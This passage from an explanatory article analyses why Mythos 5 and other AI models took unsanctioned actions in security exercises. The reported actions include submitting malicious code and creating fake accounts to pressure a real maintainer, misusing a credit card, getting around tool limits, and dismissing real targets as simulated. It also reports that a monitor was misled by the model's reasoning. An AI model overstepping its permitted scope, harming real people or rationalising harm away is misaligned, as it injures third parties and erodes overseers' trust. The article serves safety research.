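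Mythos 5 behaved similarly in an exercise that didn't involve the misconfiguration. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute hadn't told them to avoid the internet. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions.

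In the most serious case, as AISI (2026) describes it, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's false statement about internet access may have made such behavior more likely in its own exercises, but Mythos 5 evidently behaved this way without it.

### An explanation that fits everything

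Mythos 5 may have held a view of its situation that no ordinary evidence could change. By contrast, suppose a model starts out thinking a simulation is 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each output it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the outputs are independent, ten of them multiply the odds of the real internet by about 1,000 and make the two possibilities about equally likely. After 20, the real internet is about 1,000 times as likely as a simulation.

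Suppose the model considers only one kind of simulation, a perfect copy of the internet. A perfect copy produces every output as often as the original does, so each output multiplies the odds by 1, and the odds stay the same however many outputs the model sees. The research model settled on roughly this idea when it concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Mythos 5 wrote of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" after it had found several real websites.

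A perfect copy of the internet should seem very unlikely, because someone would have had to reproduce email providers, payment pages, a software registry and the security companies that scan new packages, all for one exercise. When those companies' scanners installed Mythos 5's package, the model took them for scripted actors. Each addition like this makes the supposed simulation more elaborate, which should make it less believable.

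Mythos 5 took unfamiliar details as evidence that it was in a familiar kind of situation, a test. It cited the systems' date, 2026, and security certificates from genuine organizations that it didn't recognize. A model's training data end before its release, so a correct date can look wrong to it.

That kind of situation may have been so familiar because models do much of their training on imitation websites and applications. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes with rewards, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior by saying that its environment was simulated. In one, it used a coworker's credit card without clear permission because it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was right about the sandbox, but the habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably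 tell a sandbox from the real world. As with the features that respond to famous names, recognizing a familiar type seems to have suppressed the model's usual caution.

This behavior became less common over the course of Mythos 5's training, so training didn't steadily reinforce it. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it did find that one omission probably made the behavior worse. Some training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of training for the final Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. In a later comparison, adding more such tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best.

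### Was Mythos 5 indifferent to whether the target was real?

A model that cared only about the flag would attack real and simulated targets alike, and its remarks about simulations would not influence its actions. Several results suggest this explanation. Signs that a system was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but had little effect on its actions. Five times, it responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated, although none of these steps was harmful.

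*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated versions of AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. A model's answer to a direct question may therefore not reflect what it considered while acting.

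The rest of the evidence suggests that the models weren't completely indifferent. One unambiguous line made Mythos 5 abandon its original route. The research model was even more willing to stop. When Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. It seems to have preferred quitting to attacking strangers, but the original exercise gave it no clear way to quit.

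Anthropic later ran 150 simulated exercises per model in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In 76% of Mythos 5's severely harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, its reasoning treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

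An indifferent model would not need to believe that its environment was simulated, though it might have learned to say so as an excuse. But the environments in this test were simulated, so the models were right, and some may have had good evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behavior as important evidence of a failure even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

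Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes what Claude models did on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers these cases significantly less severe. A model could do any of these things without mistaking a real site for a simulated one, so correcting that mistake would not necessarily stop a model from getting around restrictions.

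For Mythos 5, the most plausible account combines all three readings. The prompt supplied the initial belief, and the model kept it by habitually explaining away contrary evidence. But neither explains why the model was just as likely to continue when it wrote that the internet might be real. To explain that, the model must also have partly disregarded harm that was possible but not certain. The research model's behavior depended more on how it interpreted its situation, since it ran tests, drew the wrong conclusion, and readily quit when it could. Opus 4.7 had no false belief about reality, and its fault was assuming that it had permission, which it could have questioned.

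A reviewer who reads an agent's account of its actions can make the same mistake as the agent. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on the incidents. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, covers a separate risk report from August and relies on that report alone.
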